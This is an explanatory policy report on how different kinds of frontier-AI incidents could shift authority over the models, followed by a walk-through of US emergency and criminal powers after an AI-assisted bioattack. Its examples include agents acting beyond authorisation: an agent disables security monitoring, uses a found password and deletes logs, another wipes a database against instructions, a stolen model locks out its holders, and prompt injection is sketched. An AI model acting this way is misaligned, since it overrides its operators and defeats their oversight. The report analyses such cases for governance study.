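# How AI misuse attacks, loss-of-control accidents and infrastructure failures would shift control over frontier AI

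## Three kinds of AI incident and what a shift of control means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. These models can write software, answer questions about biology, or work for hours as agents, programs that act on computers and websites without a person approving each step. They can also contribute to harms ranging from a crime that someone commits with their help to a fault that stops a payment system. After a serious incident, governments, companies and courts would have to settle who decides what happens to the models next. Some people who write scenarios about AI policy think the answer would depend largely on what caused the incident. Testing that idea requires a way to tell the causes apart and a clear definition of control over the models.

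The word "control" has two meanings here. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct or stop a model. "Control over frontier AI" refers to which people and institutions have authority over the models. Operators can lose control of a model for an hour without any change in who has authority over it, and a government can take over decisions about a model that has never misbehaved.

### An attack, an accident and a failure

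A **misuse attack** is deliberate harm by people who use an AI model as a tool, with the model doing what they want. For example, a man with a grudge against a city's water company might stop its pumps with code he got a model to write.

A **loss-of-control accident** is harm that a model causes by acting outside what its operators intended or authorised, with no human attacker. Some researchers prefer the name "misalignment accident". Suppose a freight company tells an agent to cut its computing bill. Without authorisation, the agent switches off security monitoring, the largest item on the bill, then uses a password it came across to move its own work onto a supplier's servers, and deletes the log entries.

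An **infrastructure failure** is harm caused by an AI system malfunctioning in a market, grid, network or other service people depend on. It involves no attacker and no model pursuing its own aims. For example, if two hundred banks licensed the same model to screen payments and it misread a date format after an update, they could all reject their customers' wages on the same morning.

Three questions separate the cases.

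| | Was there a human attacker? | Did the model do what its operator asked? | Did one failure hit many users at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attack | Yes | Usually yes, because the attacker is the operator | Sometimes |
| Loss-of-control accident | No | No: it took steps that nobody had authorised | Sometimes |
| Infrastructure failure | No | No: it malfunctioned while doing the assigned task | Typically |

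This division is close to the one in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts risks mainly by which party, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes are harms without an adversary, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper also includes structural risks, in which many people, organisations and systems interact badly and no single one is at fault. It covers mistakes only briefly because Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from them much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

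That confidence is weaker where many customers rely on one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents built on the same base model may fail in the same way at the same time, though it notes that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. This risk is the reason to ask about many users. The answer distinguishes a local software bug from an event that a bank regulator or grid operator has to deal with, but it does not identify an attacker or a disobedient model.

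The attacker in an incident can be hard to spot. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its own user. If a bank's agent starts emptying accounts this way, the model will look out of control to the bank, but the incident is a misuse attack because a person planned the theft.

Telling an accident from a failure is even harder. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the system knowingly caused harm that its developer did not intend, though they concede that they define "knowingly" very broadly. Developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did. In the first days after an incident, investigators would depend on logs held by the developer or its customer. The company under suspicion would therefore probably have an early say in how people classify the event.

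### What counts as losing control

One real event shows how much the published definitions of loss of control disagree. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite instructions not to change anything.

Whether the wiped database counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and on a literal reading the incident qualifies. It does not qualify under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition from the research organisation RAND falls somewhere between. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss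 of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", and the word "potentially" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* requires that the operator be unable to prevent, constrain or revert the outcome, so the answer may depend on whether anyone kept a backup.

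A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has the broadest definition. It includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from its operators' rules or operates beyond its intended scope. The database case fits at least the first two descriptions.

So the definitions differ on whether people must be unable to recover, and on how bad the harm must be. They also differ on how capable the system has to be, since some researchers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than humans. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to get round this by proposing degrees:

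- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate the losses in dollars. They classified eight of the 12 as bounded and four as strict. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. This is $1 billion adjusted for inflation, the level of losses at which a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Under this scheme, the wiped database is a deviation, which the researchers do not count as loss of control.

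The scheme is useful but less precise than it looks. It has two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Apollo Research had no separate data for persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both, so the chart effectively has only one dimension. The lower boundary also reflects which disasters scholars have chosen to write about. Still, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo's summary of the same work, makes the sound practical point that each degree of loss of control calls for its own legal obligations, and that lumping them together invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones.

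In the broad sense, a "loss-of-control accident" is any harm from a model acting outside its authorisation, which includes deviations as well as more serious degrees of lost control. A narrower sense might exclude the events that governments have actually faced, including the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses "loss of control" more broadly than this section does, dividing it into "adversarial" and "accidental" kinds. In the adversarial kind, a system intentionally undermines human control, which is a loss-of-control accident in the sense above. The accidental kind includes groups of agents that drain a market's liquidity before anyone can step in, which is closer to an infrastructure failure. Gruetzemacher separates the two because they need different responses.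 Automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, suit a runaway interaction that ends once the link is broken. An opponent that adapts calls for escalating measures that officials authorise deliberately, up to shutting down networks or power.

No agreed threshold tells officials when to begin either response. Somani and colleagues found none in the developers' own safety frameworks.

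### Who holds control over frontier AI now

Control over frontier AI consists of the powers to decide what to train, who may use a model, when to release it or shut it down, and who inspects it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. This also applies to institutions. For example, a company can keep running a model day to day while a government decides which countries may have it.

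By default, the company decides what to train, whom to serve and when to release. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a safety framework. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for such bills and doubts about what a divided government can enact. The federal executive branch's most direct control is over access, because an export-control directive can forbid a developer to transfer a technology to foreign persons without permission, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did.

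Authority is moving fastest in inspection. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines the government set after a White House meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told the laboratories to report incidents.

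Under California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must already report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These duties give California information but no power to stop a training run or refuse a release.

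Even that is in dispute. An executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, as first written, would have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors announced a revision in November 2026 that would let stricter state laws stand.

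Congress can investigate without the president's signature, and it seems likely to. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies among the subjects of oversight that lawmakers have promised. Courts act only when someone brings a case. They can then decide who pays for a harm and whether a federal order or a state law stands.

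**Standing** here means a developer's credibility and access where decisions about AI are made, not the legal right to sue. A developer with high standing hears about a rule while officials are still drafting it. Officials accept its tests as evidence and its account of an incident as a starting point. A developer that has lost standing learns of the rule when it is published, and gets a subpoena instead of an invitation like the one six companies had on 3 December.

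Standing and control can move in opposite directions. A government that restricts who can use a model takes control away from its developer. But if the government then needs the developer's engineers to explain what the model can do, the developer may end up with more influence than before. A company could also keep all its legal powers and find that nobody in Washington believes its safety claims.

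### Two cases that fit badly

Suppose an extortionist tells an AI agent to lock the files of one dental-supply firm and demand a ransom. The agent gets in, finds a login that the firm shares with a hospital group, and locks the hospitals' files as well. The extortionist wants money without attracting attention, so he orders the agent to stop, but it continues.

There is a human attacker, so the case starts as a misuse attack. But he did not ask for the harm to the hospitals and tried to prevent it. Officials would look at how broad his instructions were, since "lock this firm" and "lock whatever you can reach" lead to different conclusions about the hospitals. They would also check the logs for the stop command and look for signs that he had removed the developer's safeguards. My guess is that they would call it a crime at first, simply because there is a person to arrest. That label would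 become hard to defend if the agent kept locking files while he was in custody.

California's statute lists a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among its dangers, with no exception for a user who is a criminal. That clause applies only to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Below that scale, the developer would have to report a loss of control that caused death or bodily injury, but the statute does not define loss of control. Whether the developer had to report could therefore depend more on whether a patient was harmed than on what the agent did.

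Suppose thieves copy an unreleased model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. For eight months they run the model secretly on rented servers abroad. Then the copy starts opening accounts and moving money to pay for its own hosting, and the thieves find that it has locked them out.

It is more accurate to treat this case as two incidents. The theft was a crime committed by people, but no human attacker directed the later harm, so that harm is a loss-of-control accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this classification, because it allows that loss of control can follow from a human decision to release a highly agentic system. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a misaligned model recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, and they advise using the safeguards for both kinds of risk.

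The official response would depend partly on who the thieves were, because the involvement of a foreign intelligence service would make the theft a national security matter from the first day. It would also depend on whether anyone could still switch off the stolen copy. The developer could not, so officials would lose the response they would ask for first in an ordinary accident. If the thieves had retrained the model, the developer could argue that they had caused its behaviour. Otherwise, investigators would want to know whether the original, still running in the developer's data centres, might do the same.

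California's law treats weight theft as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury, so the statute would not have required the developer to report the theft alone during the eight quiet months.

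## The argument that the kind of incident decides who takes control

Calling an event an attack, an accident or a failure matters only if the name changes what happens next. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Each kind of harm has its own legal **trigger**, the fact or formal finding that must exist before officials can use a power. Evidence of a crime opens one set of powers. A public-health emergency, a threat to the power supply, or a risk that technology will reach foreign persons opens others.
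2. The trigger determines the **lead agency**, the government body in charge of the response.
3. The lead agency brings its own instruments and habits. Criminal investigators look for a suspect and treat the company that holds the logs as a witness. Safety inspectors look for a defect and treat the company as the subject.
4. Blame falls on whoever intended the harm or, if nobody did, on whoever built the thing that caused it. Developers therefore gain standing after a misuse attack and lose it after a loss-of-control accident.

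Suppose a man uses a model's advice to grow a pathogen and kills forty people. In another incident, an AI agent told to cut a hospital group's electricity bill overrides a lock on the ventilator circuits, and forty people die. On this argument, the first developer would spend the following month in government meetings explaining what its model could teach other attackers, while the second would spend it answering inspectors who no longer trust its safety tests.

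Each step of the argument can fail. Legal triggers overlap, so officials may be able to choose the one they prefer. A trigger determines the lead agency only if someone has already assigned the work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the federal government still needed to clarify which agency would do what, and warned that a staffer who received an alarming report about a model might not know whom to tell.

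The step about blame is the most doubtful. The developer of the poisoner's model did not want anyone to die, but it built the model, tested it and decided it was safe to sell. The argument works only if officials and the public stay focused on the poisoner. The argument is also vague about infrastructure failures. If one model rejects wage payments at two hundred banks, bank regulators would presumably lead, but they might blame the banks for relying on the model as much as the developer for supplying it.

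### Three rival explanations

Perhaps only the scale of the damage determines how governments respond. Officials might open an inquiry after three deaths but use every power they have after three thousand, whether or not the model was following instructions. Large incidents of every kind would then bring similar crackdowns, and developers would lose control after an attack just as they would after an accident.

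The politics of the sitting administration could instead decide who takes control. A president who sees AI companies as national champions might protect them after an accident, while one who distrusts them might punish them for a crime someone else committed. If so, we should expect similar incidents to end differently under different presidents. Two developers with near-identical accidents might also fare differently because one was on better terms with the White House.

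Finally, officials may use whatever legal power is most readily available. Congress can take years to pass a law, whereas an agency can issue an order under an existing one within days. The signs would be officials using powers that Congress wrote for another purpose, citing legal grounds that fit the event badly, and using the same power after quite different incidents. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic is an obvious case to check for these signs.

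The online essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes a version of this argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The essay argues that current national-security laws are already broad enough, that officials would visit informally before issuing any order, and that governments do what they want in a perceived crisis. The writer says they have no expertise in government or law and took the list of relevant statutes from a chatbot. The argument is a plausible hunch with little legal analysis behind it.

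The four explanations lead to different expectations when one feature of an incident changes and the others stay the same.

| What decides the outcome | Same damage, different cause | Same cause, far more damage | Same cause and damage, different president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident | Different lead agency; developers gain standing after an attack and lose it after an accident | Same agency, using more force | Little change |
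| Severity | Same response | Much harsher response | Little change |
| Politics | Response depends on the company's relations with the White House | Same attitude to the company | Different response |
| Nearest instrument | Same instrument | Same instrument, used more widely | Change only if the available powers have changed |

More than one explanation can be true. Severity might decide whether a government acts at all, and the kind of incident might then decide what it does.

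### What scenario writers have predicted

Wasil and colleagues wrote three emergencies and asked how the federal government could detect, prevent or respond to each.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a model to automate its own AI research, which speeds up about tenfold. Safety staff ask for a slowdown, leadership refuses, and eventually nobody can control the model. In the theft scenario, a foreign power steals the weights of an equally capable model, probably with an insider's help, while its developer is trying to pause work on it. In the biological scenario, a company publishes a model's weights although some of its scientists are worried. Within months, people find a cheap way around the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with weapons.

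For the runaway research programme, Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. They speculate that the United States would then probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with other powers. For the theft, they suggest locking down data centres, disrupting the attacker's operations and working more closely with leading developers. For the biological case, they suggest that the government could prohibit some open releases or require developers to prove them safe.

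Wasil and colleagues' predictions depend mostly on the model's capability and little on the kind of incident. In their scenarios, the developer loses most after the accident and becomes a partner when it is the victim of a crime, which seems to support the argument. But they expect nationalisation because such a model would be too dangerous for private companies to handle, whether it escaped or was stolen. They propose a secure national laboratory in the theft scenario too, and they raise outright nationalisation for a model that could do five to ten years of military research in one year, without any accident.

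The paper also describes a response after the incident only in its loss-of-control scenario. The other two scenarios focus on prevention, because nobody can recall weights that are already public or stolen. The paper therefore doesn't compare the same kind of response across all three.

Nationalisation is an extreme outcome anyway. **Soft nationalization** is the idea that a government would gain influence over AI companies step by step, without necessarily owning them. Its proponents point out that several of these companies are worth more than a trillion dollars and have built AI into the rest of their business. They think policymakers would fear losing the American lead in AI and would prefer lighter measures that met their security needs. Full ownership would be a last resort. The proposed levers range widely:

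| Area | Lighter levers | Heavier levers |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and management | Monitoring; officials posted inside the company | Board seats; government approval of executives |
| Government projects | Contracts; joint research | Moving laboratories into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Licences; advance approval; research bans |
| Customers and uses | Identity checks; reports of misuse | Government as sole distributor |
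| Computing power | Registers of chips and large clusters | Caps on use; central allocation |
| Staff and research | Security clearances | Travel limits; classified research |
| Security and containment | Cybersecurity rules; outside audits | An off-switch held by a federal agency |
| Ownership and profit | Minority stakes | Full acquisition; capped returns |

Distinguishing between types of control is more useful than asking whether a government has taken over, because an official posted inside a company mainly affects inspection and a customer blacklist mainly affects access. However, "nationalisation" is too broad a label for these measures, since drug makers are also subject to inspections and licences but are not generally considered nationalised.

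The stories that illustrate the idea do not fit the claim that developers gain standing from misuse. When researchers leave for lucrative jobs in China and Saudi Arabia, the American government imposes light controls. When China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms, Washington demands security clearances and seats on company boards. Its heaviest response is to buy a fictional biotech start-up outright because the company's vaccine research makes it easy to design targeted viruses. It does this out of fear of misuse alone, although there has been no attack and no model has disobeyed.

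The forecasting platform Metaculus published a similar story after a 2023 workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In it, a terrorist cell uses a model to hack politicians' email and security cameras, and mixes real blackmail material with convincing fakes. Politicians resign, several people kill themselves, and another is assassinated. The United States then leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above roughly 10^28 computing operations. Although the incident is a misuse attack, the treaty stops every frontier developer from training a larger model.

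### Forecasts about government control

Participants in the Metaculus workshop also estimated a 10 percent chance that the United States would limit training compute by 2025, rising to 30 percent if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. They defined this as a disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The definition covers attacks, accidents and failures alike, so the forecasts suggest that an incident matters but don't show whether its cause does. Only five or six people answered each question on average. Both estimates made it more likely that there would be no limit, and the United States had none by the end of 2025.

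*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) describes a more careful exercise with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants imagined that, by the end of 2035, an American project had built the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, and estimated how likely it was that the government had led the project. To count as leading it, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and acquire the finished model.

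The average answer was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The participants split that total by form:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company, for example under the Defense Production Act | 3% |

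The forecasts did not assume an incident, but the participants' reasons are relevant to the rival explanations. One thought a sudden disaster could push the government into nationalising a company. Another replied that officials would probably know enough about companies' progress to avoid such a surprise. Three thought the political climate ruled out nationalisation, and five said compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Participants also named the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections as sources of uncertainty. Based on these answers, politics and fear of a rival state seem at least as important as anything an AI model might do.

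The definition is too strict to settle who gains control after an incident. The forecast would count development as private even if the president could stop any training run, as long as he did not acquire the model. An export-control order would not change that classification either. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also found that three hours of discussion and data on 35 historical innovations barely changed participants' estimates. Their opening estimates explained about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones.

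### Exercises with officials in the room

Researchers at RAND have come closer to watching officials make the choice by running two-hour exercises in which players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, with fifty players in total. Some were current or former officials, and most of the others were analysts.

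The game opens after a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched the attack. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are now spreading around the world and seizing factories.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and considered moving first in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The death toll was the same in every case, so severity alone cannot explain these differences. The players agreed on some steps whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical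 infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

This is good evidence that the cause of an incident shapes a government's response, but much weaker evidence about control over frontier AI, because the disagreement was mostly about foreign policy. Players mentioned AI companies as possible partners because they thought the government lacked the skills to analyse a rogue model quickly. Officials would need that help most after a loss-of-control accident, which is when, according to the argument, developers would lose their standing.

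RAND's biological exercise fits the argument just as poorly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to pursue particular threat actors. Restricting the models would take control away from developers even though people had misused the models. The players' top priority, better biological surveillance, would leave developers' control unchanged.

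Exercise designers often combine several kinds of incident. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players representing American agencies handled a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. The scenario then added foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AGI. Real crises may well combine incidents in this way, but the design makes it impossible to tell which element drove the players' decisions.

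An agency's habits can also shape the design of an exercise. In June 2024 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the government's first AI incident exercise with industry. More than fifty experts spent four hours on a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information between companies and government. We would expect this focus if agencies treat AI incidents as versions of the problems they already handle, but it fits the nearest-instrument explanation equally well.

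These exercises can show what officials would want to know first and which options they would find hard to combine, but not the probability that the government will take control of a developer. Smith and colleagues present games as a way to explore poorly understood problems, and say that many more runs are needed before judging which policies are best. In their exercise, players discussed courses of action that the organisers had prepared, and the organisers adjusted the scenario between runs. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

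The rules also remove much of the politics. Players represented a department's interests but did not have to act like any real officeholder, and they faced no lobbyists, judges or voters. Using more senior players solves only part of the problem. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) worked with fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time, but in Germany, the Netherlands and France, whose governments have different legal powers from the US government.

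A direct test would give similar groups of officials the same death toll, change only the cause, and ask each group what to do about the developer. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, and they could ask those players what to do about the developer.

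## Which United States authorities an AI-assisted biological attack would activate

Unlike players in an exercise, who can recommend almost anything, real officials need legal authority for each step. Suppose that in March 2027, hospitals on both sides of the Missouri–Kansas line admit 19 people with a pneumonia that their laboratories cannot identify. Six months later, investigators trace the outbreak to a former brewery technician who worked out parts of his method with an AI model. In the first weeks, nobody treating the patients suspects him or the model.

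### The first month

States have most of the power at the start of the response. Governors can declare emergencies under state law, as American Action Forum's *Public Health Emergencies in the United States* explains, and state health officers can isolate patients and close buildings. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) normally joins at a state's request.

On day 12, with 140 cases in five states, the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares a **public health emergency**. The U.S. Code's *Public health emergencies* allows this when a disease presents an emergency, or when an emergency "otherwise exists", which includes bioterrorist attacks. The first condition is enough here, so the Secretary doesn't have to determine whether anyone caused the outbreak. The Secretary could make the same declaration for a natural epidemic, or for one that a model had set off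 by itself.

The declaration mostly gives the Health Secretary powers over money, staff and paperwork, according to *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a guide from the Health Department's preparedness office (ASPR). The Secretary can make grants, sign contracts, fund research into the cause of the disease, hire temporary staff without the usual competition and extend reporting deadlines. The declaration also opens emergency funds, if Congress has put money in them. The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours and keep the Justice Department and the FBI informed. The declaration lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary extends it, so this one would need its first extension in the fourth month.

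Federal **quarantine** does not depend on that declaration. CDC can detain people it reasonably believes are infected if they are travelling between states or are likely to infect others who will. The power covers only diseases a president has listed by executive order. The list includes any severe respiratory illness that spreads between people and could cause a pandemic, so the new virus would qualify without being listed by name. An engineered infection with different symptoms might need a new order first.

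States would still make most decisions about lockdowns. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a CDC ban on evictions, reasoning that the quarantine law authorises measures aimed directly at the disease, such as isolation and fumigation.

### Money, medicines and lawsuits

By week five the hospitals are short of staff, and the president uses two more statutes. The **Stafford Act**, the disaster-relief law, normally requires a governor to ask for help, but the president can declare an emergency without a request where the responsibility is mainly federal. The Federal Emergency Management Agency can then pay for field hospitals and protective equipment. Under the **National Emergencies Act**, the president decides what counts as an emergency, because Congress did not define the term. The proclamation only makes available powers in other statutes, and the president must name the ones he is using.

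The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* describes a similar build-up of emergency declarations in 2020. The Health Secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, and the president announced a Stafford Act emergency on 13 March. The Secretary can waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules only when a public health emergency and a presidential declaration are both in force.

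In week nine a company has a promising but unapproved antiviral drug. **Emergency authorisation** requires a finding separate from the declaration on day 12. The Secretary of Homeland Security can make this finding if there is a heightened risk of attack with a biological agent, and the Secretary of Defense can make it if there is a threat to troops. The Health Secretary can also make it without evidence of an attack, if the emergency could affect national security. The Food and Drug Administration can then authorise the drug if it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative exists.

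Smaller powers help at this stage. According to ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary*, the Secretary can let people obtain some emergency medicines without a prescription. The Secretary can also exempt a laboratory for 30 days, renewable once, from the rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government lists as especially dangerous.

None of these authorities can supply a drug that nobody has developed. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

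The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) lets the Health Secretary give the people who make, distribute and administer listed products, such as medicines, immunity from claims over injuries those products cause. The Secretary must first find that a disease is an emergency, or could credibly become one, and then publish a declaration. The main exception to the immunity is wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone.

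Congress defined "manufacturer" broadly enough to include the supplier of a research tool used in designing the product. A frontier developer whose model helped to find the antiviral could therefore have immunity for the drug but not for the help its model gave the attacker. This situation is plausible, since OpenAI is working to give officials Rosalind, a version of GPT for biological defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

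White House staff would have to coordinate these powers, and that coordination is the part of the system that has weakened most. By the end of President Biden's term, up to 30 White House staff worked on biological security. Former officials told The Inquirer anonymously that there have since been periods when nobody there worked on it full-time. The Trump administration removed everyone from the pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. A White House official told the newspaper that work on biological policy had continued for over a year, but did not address questions about staffing.

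No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies* describes Biden's 2022 strategy, which set out tasks for agencies across the government. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* calls for a revised strategy, with the national security adviser in charge of biodefence.

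### The outbreak becomes a criminal case

In week eleven, geneticists report that the virus contains a genetic sequence found in none of its natural relatives. The FBI opens a criminal investigation. A 2003 presidential directive makes the Attorney General responsible for investigating terrorist acts and threats, normally through the FBI. The Health Department continues to run the medical response.

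Six months would be quick for a case like this. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and sickened 17, according to *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense* by Robert O'Brien, who was national security adviser in Trump's first term. The FBI did not publicly name the scientist it held responsible until August 2008, after he had died, and no court tested the case against him.

The main charge would be under the federal biological-weapons statute, which makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Prosecutors would have to prove what the defendant made and what he intended to use it for, but not where he learned to make it.

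The statute also applies to anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do these things, so it would not cover a company that did not know what its customer was doing. The Justice Department can seek an injunction against prohibited conduct or preparation for it. An inventive prosecutor might seek one over a model that was still helping other attackers, but would have to persuade a judge that selling access to a general-purpose program amounts to preparing an attack.

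In week sixteen, agents find the technician's workshop, which still contains live cultures. The Attorney General could ask for **military support** under a law covering biological and chemical emergencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense must agree that the threat is serious and that civilian agencies lack the necessary expertise. Military specialists can then help contain or dispose of the material, but they generally cannot make arrests or take part in searches.

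### Who sold the DNA

Packaging in the workshop leads the FBI to a company that makes DNA to order. Legitimate laboratories buy such DNA every day, and many suppliers voluntarily check orders against sequences from dangerous organisms. How much the FBI learns depends on whether the company checked the buyer and kept the records.

Federal policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening has changed repeatedly. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and a Biden executive order then tied screening to federal funding. The 2024 framework that followed, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes, told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that met its requirements. In May 2025 President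 Trump ordered a replacement, which the White House published on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan explain that new rules require anyone receiving federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, verify customers, and keep records for at least eight years. Screeners approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher's institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a violation.

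The policy would not have stopped the technician, because it comes fully into force in October 2027, seven months after the first cases, and does not cover private buyers. Severance and Jordan note that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy.

Bills before Congress would close the gap. Senator Tom Cotton's proposal would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis providers to screen all orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories also ask for detailed order records that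 investigators could use (Mint, *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum for mandatory screening partly to this industry support, but warns of congressional gridlock and of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator.

AI companies give up little by supporting these bills, because the duties fall on other firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November policy likewise binds suppliers and customers but not necessarily the developers of AI models. However, Anthropic also proposed in June 2026 that frontier developers should test for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency.

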